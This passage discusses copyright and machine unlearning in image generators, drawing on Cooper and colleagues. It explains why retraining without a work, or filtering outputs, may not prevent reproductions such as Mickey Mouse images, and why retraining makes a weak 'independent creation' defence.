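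A complaint about reproduction calls for a behavioural specification, under which the system must not give users infringing copies. Retraining without the work may not prevent such copies. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The images included people's own photos from places such as Disney World, and the model can still produce pictures that look like Mickey Mouse.

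A filter addresses this complaint more directly, but nobody has a formula for substantial similarity. Copying a colour scheme might matter for one picture and not for another, and a filter strict enough to block every infringing image of Mickey Mouse would also block parodies and other cartoon mice. The filter has to recognise Mickey Mouse to block him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

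A company accused of copying an artist's work might defend itself by retraining its model without that work and showing that the new model produces much the same picture, since independent creation doesn't infringe copyright. Cooper and colleagues think this argument is wrong, partly because chance in training could also explain a difference between two models' pictures. The company could reduce that problem by training many models with the work and many without it, and comparing how often each group produces the picture. It would still have to rule out other copies and imitations in the training data. If fans had redrawn the artist's character and their drawings stayed in the retain set, the retrained models would have learned the character from the artist's work indirectly.
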